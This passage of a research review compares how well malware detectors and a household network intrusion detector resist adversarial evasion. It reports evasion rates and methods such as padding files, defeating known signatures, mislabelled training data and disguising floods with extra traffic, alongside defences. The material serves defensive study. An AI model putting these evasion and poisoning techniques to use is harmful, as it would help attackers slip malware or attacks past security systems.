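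The robustness test applied attacks to 5,000 malicious programs, replacing or adding content without changing what a program does. The attacker could see a detector's scores and had up to 500 queries per program. The robustness score works like Rajhans and Khawarev's robustness index. It is the share of altered programs that the detector still catches, averaged over a range of budgets, here counted in bytes changed or added.

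| Detector | Overall | Accuracy at first | Accuracy later | Robustness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on EMBER features | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| BBDnn, a network that reads 100 KB of the file | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| BBDnn voting over fixed-size chunks | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| MalConv, a network that reads 2 MB | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
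| ResNet18, which treats the file as a picture | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The boosted trees ranked first overall and on every measure except speed, without any robust training. MalConv was just as accurate on ordinary files but far easier to evade, so that accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. BBDnn may be robust partly because its input is only the first 100 KB of a file, so anything an attacker adds after that never reaches the network.

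The researchers credit the trees' success to hand-designed features. But the boosted trees were the only one of the 30 models to use such features and the only one built from trees, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of the features from the effect of the trees. It also left out models trained on altered programs, because that training takes too long. Detectors designed to give mathematical guarantees faced only attacks built against other models, and most still scored poorly.

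### The same features, evaded 98% of the time

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, May 2026) reports very different results for boosted trees on EMBER features. Košťál and Jureček ran five attack tools in six set-ups on two malware collections and kept the best altered version of each program. The model released with EMBER in 2018 had detected 18,750 of the original programs in the first collection and 25,204 in the second. The tools produced versions that evaded it for 98.35% of those detected in the first collection and 92.20% in the second.

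Several differences help to explain the gap between this result and a robustness score of 0.80. Košťál and Jureček used a stricter alarm threshold, meant to keep false positives below 0.1%, while *EXE-Bench* allowed 1%. Evasion is easier when the detector needs more evidence to raise an alarm. Half of their set-ups targeted this model, and they counted a success if any tool worked. Their tools could also make more kinds of edit, including compressing a whole program. They did not check that the altered programs still worked, so some of the evasions may be useless to an attacker.

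Newer detectors were much harder to evade. The boosted-tree model released with *EMBER2024* detected 97.6% of the original programs in the first collection, compared with 42.1% for the 2018 model, and none of the tools could evade it easily. Most of ten leading antivirus products also resisted evasion well, though some of the other products on VirusTotal were very vulnerable. A team that tests its defence only against the 2018 model may therefore be measuring that model's weakness. The newer model used newer data and more features, and the experiment doesn't show which of these helped.

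### A detector with several stages

An attack that beats one model may still fail against a product with several stages. Ponte and colleagues built OBELISK, a system that follows the common commercial pattern. It checks a program against 236 signatures, then classifies it with boosted trees on EMBER features, then with a neural network whose input is a report of the program's behaviour in an emulator. They compared 37 versions, using edited copies of 700 malicious programs and attackers with four levels of knowledge.

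In the standard version, the signatures stopped about 75% of the altered programs when the attacker didn't know them, but only about 25% when the attacker did. Much of the protection at this stage therefore came from keeping the signatures secret.

The standard version sends every program that the first two stages don't flag as malicious to the emulator. It was the most robust version overall, but took at least four seconds per program on average. The faster versions let the trees clear programs with very low malice scores. The fastest version to train detected about 96% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, and cleared any program with a score of 3.7% or less. Attackers could then get past the entire system just by getting a low enough score from the trees. This version's last stage, trained on 3,373 behaviour reports instead of 67,611, stopped almost none of the attacks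 that got past the first two.

A band of uncertain scores is useful for alerting only if the next check can correctly identify what reaches it. Attackers can also slow the system down, since each altered program that gets past the first two stages needs several seconds in the emulator. OBELISK's robustness figures are upper limits, because the researchers attacked only the signatures and trees, then tested the resulting programs on the whole system.

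*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that the security of Gmail's malware classifier depends partly on a single neural network, which attackers can fool with files designed against a similar model. Fairly simple defences made the network 75% more robust.

### Retraining in rounds

If edits to files are what matter, a defender can train on edited files. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, treat this as a game in which the attacker responds to each new model. The defender looks for the model parameters θ that

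minimise the average of L(f_θ(x + δ*(θ)), y),

where L is the error, y is the correct label and δ*(θ) is the edit that best evades the current model f_θ. Robust splitting has the same structure, but here the attacker chooses from edits to a program instead of points in a box.

The researchers approximate the solution in rounds:

1. Train a random forest on ordinary benign and malicious programs.
2. Run an attack tool that learns from the forest's answers which edits work, and collect the programs that get through.
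3. Add them to the training data with the correct label, "malicious", and train the forest again.
4. Attack the new forest, and repeat until the tool finds few or no new evasions.

They tested the method on three malware families, attacking each finished forest with the same tool.

| Family | Evasion: ordinary forest | Evasion: one retraining | Evasion: several rounds | New evasive programs in each round |
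|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% | 130, 139, 5, 4 |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% | 128, 118, 25, 99, 1 |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% | 155, 155, 155 |

A single retraining almost solved the problem for Mokes but did little for DCRat, where the tool found as many evasions in the third round as in the first. Accuracy on unaltered programs did not fall. Retraining the whole forest also avoids a weakness of adversarial boosting, which keeps early trees that were trained on few attacks.

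The results cover one tool and its set of edits, and do not guarantee robustness against others. Each forest separated only one family from benign programs, using 500 samples in total. The percentages for Strab are consistent with a test set of 53 malicious programs, in which case 1.89% would be a single program. The method needs much larger tests before a vendor could rely on it.

It also needs correct labels, as Košťál and Jureček's experiments show. On one collection, their own boosted-tree model missed 26.1% of altered programs. When they added altered programs wrongly labelled benign, equal to 0.5% of the training data, it missed 92.8%. Its F1 on ordinary programs stayed at 0.996, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem. Adding correctly labelled altered programs generally made evasion harder. A vendor that takes its labels from older detectors could therefore make its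 model worse if the altered programs fool those detectors too.

### Voting over damaged copies

Randomised smoothing, another remedy, aims for a mathematical guarantee. It classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a vote, because a small change to the input should rarely change the outcome. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to boosted trees on 2,381 EMBER features, divided into groups of about 50. Each copy has some groups set to zero and random noise in part of the rest. The model trains on such copies of malicious programs, and at test time it classifies 50 copies of each input and takes a vote.

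The researchers convert the vote into a radius,

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the size of the noise, p is a cautious lower estimate of the winning side's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. In their example, 90 of 100 copies vote "malicious" and σ is 0.3. The lower estimate is about 0.78, so R is about 0.23, and the verdict should survive any change with a straight-line length below 0.23.

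However, this formula doesn't prove the stated radius for this design, because the theorem behind it assumes noise in every feature and the method adds noise to only some of them. For example, suppose the underlying model calls a program malicious if one feature exceeds 0.5, and the feature's value is 0.501. If each copy loses 20% of the groups and has noise in 10% of the remaining features, about 38 of 50 copies will vote "malicious", which gives a radius of more than 0.02. But lowering the feature by only 0.002 leaves about two votes for "malicious".

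Even a valid radius would cover only changes to numbers, not edits to programs. EMBER's features include the file size in bytes, so adding one byte exceeds a radius of 0.23 unless the defender rescales that feature.

The test results need similar care. Giri and colleagues used a program that rewrites malware while preserving its behaviour.

| Test on rewritten malware | Recall: base model | Recall: smoothed model |
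|---|---|---|
| Rewriting alone | 99.80% | 99.86% |
| Rewriting, plus noise in 10% of feature groups | 94.77% | 99.86% |
| Rewriting, plus noise in 40% of feature groups | 84.14% | 99.60% |

Rewriting real programs barely affected the base model, so almost all of the smoothed model's advantage in recall (the share of malware detected) comes from noise that the researchers added to the numbers afterwards. That noise resembles the noise used to train the smoothed model, and the researchers did not choose it to cause errors. The combined attack therefore shows that the smoothed model resists random damage, not that it resists an attacker who searches for a working program that evades the vote. In *EXE-Bench*, smoothing made the BBDnn network less robust to edited programs.

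### Attack traffic on a household network

Tests on network traffic have a similar weakness. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that studies altering real packets have not checked whether the altered traffic still works as an attack.

*AdIoTack*, a 2022 study by Pashamokhtari, Batista and Habibi Gharakheili, is an exception. It ran attacks on a live network of nine household devices and counted the packets that reached the victim. The anomaly detector was a random forest that was trained only on the devices' benign traffic and raised an alert when traffic fitted its device poorly. The attacker knew the whole model and wanted to use the devices to flood another machine.

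The forest caught the unmodified floods, but the researchers could hide many of them by adding other traffic, equal to 2% of the attack packets for one kind of flood and 14% for another. Adding more traffic made the attack look more normal. On the live network, the attack was impossible on three devices, and its success on some others depended on matching the timing of the forest's minute-by-minute checks.

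The weakness was that some leaves set no upper limit on a feature. Suppose a leaf for normal traffic requires more than 100 packets of one type. A device that sends a million of them reaches the same leaf as one that sends 101. The researchers therefore added a check before the leaf that sends any value above the device's maximum in the training data to a new leaf marked malicious. They first patched features that a path tested only against a lower limit, then added a limit on one vulnerable feature to every leaf. Neither patch required retraining, and the first left accuracy at 96% and the false positive rate at 0.09%.

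The patched forest caught 92% of the disguised attacks, including every flood of one kind. For the other kind, it caught 63% of small floods, 75% of medium ones and all the large ones. Because these attacks targeted the old forest, the researchers repeated their search on the patched one. The search found no way to hide a flood of more than 600 packets a minute, although smaller floods could still pass. They ran this second test on feature lists, not on the live network.

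The patch suits devices with simple, repetitive traffic. A laptop's busiest minute in training may be a poor predictor of its busiest minute next month, so the same limits could cause many false alarms.

### What this means for each view

The table sorts the main defences by what testers actually altered.

| Defence | What testers altered | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Robust splits, including GROOT and TREANT | feature lists | edits to working files |
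| Large-spread ensembles | feature lists, with proof | whether real edits stay inside the budget |
| Cost-aware trees for spam links | feature lists, within expert cost limits | real redirect chains |
| Monotone Android detectors | feature lists, using the known effects of real code fragments | rebuilt apps |
| Forest retrained in rounds | programs | other attack tools and most malware families |
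| PDFrate's "uncertain" label | PDFs | attackers who aim below the alert threshold |
| OC-score and Iceman | feature lists | edited files or live attack traffic |
| Patched household forest | live traffic before the patch, feature lists after it | the patched forest on a live network |

Robust training has the strongest proofs, but its supporters have not yet shown that the proofs cover real edits. They could edit a sample of programs, record how the features change together, and train against a region that contains those changes. Training against a uniform box gives them no reason to expect the protection that *EXE-Bench* or OBELISK was meant to measure.

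The guarantee of a monotone classifier carries over better to real files because it is based on an edit that attackers can make, but it still depends on the features. Padding a file never lowers its count of embedded objects, but it can lower the share of the file made up of a given byte value, so a monotone model that used byte shares would lose its protection against padding.

The evidence for alerts is also mixed. The PDF mimicry tests used real documents, but the OC-score's best results came from tests that changed numbers. A file edit that changes hundreds of features might produce a more unusual list of leaves than the small changes in the number tests, which would help the defender. But content copied from benign programs might lead to more familiar leaves.

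The sceptics' argument that a fully reliable alert already amounts to a robust two-label classifier applies to edited files as well as changed numbers. No study described so far has trained trees on program features with GROOT or a similar method and then attacked them by editing working programs. None has compared such trees with an alerting system under the same edits either.
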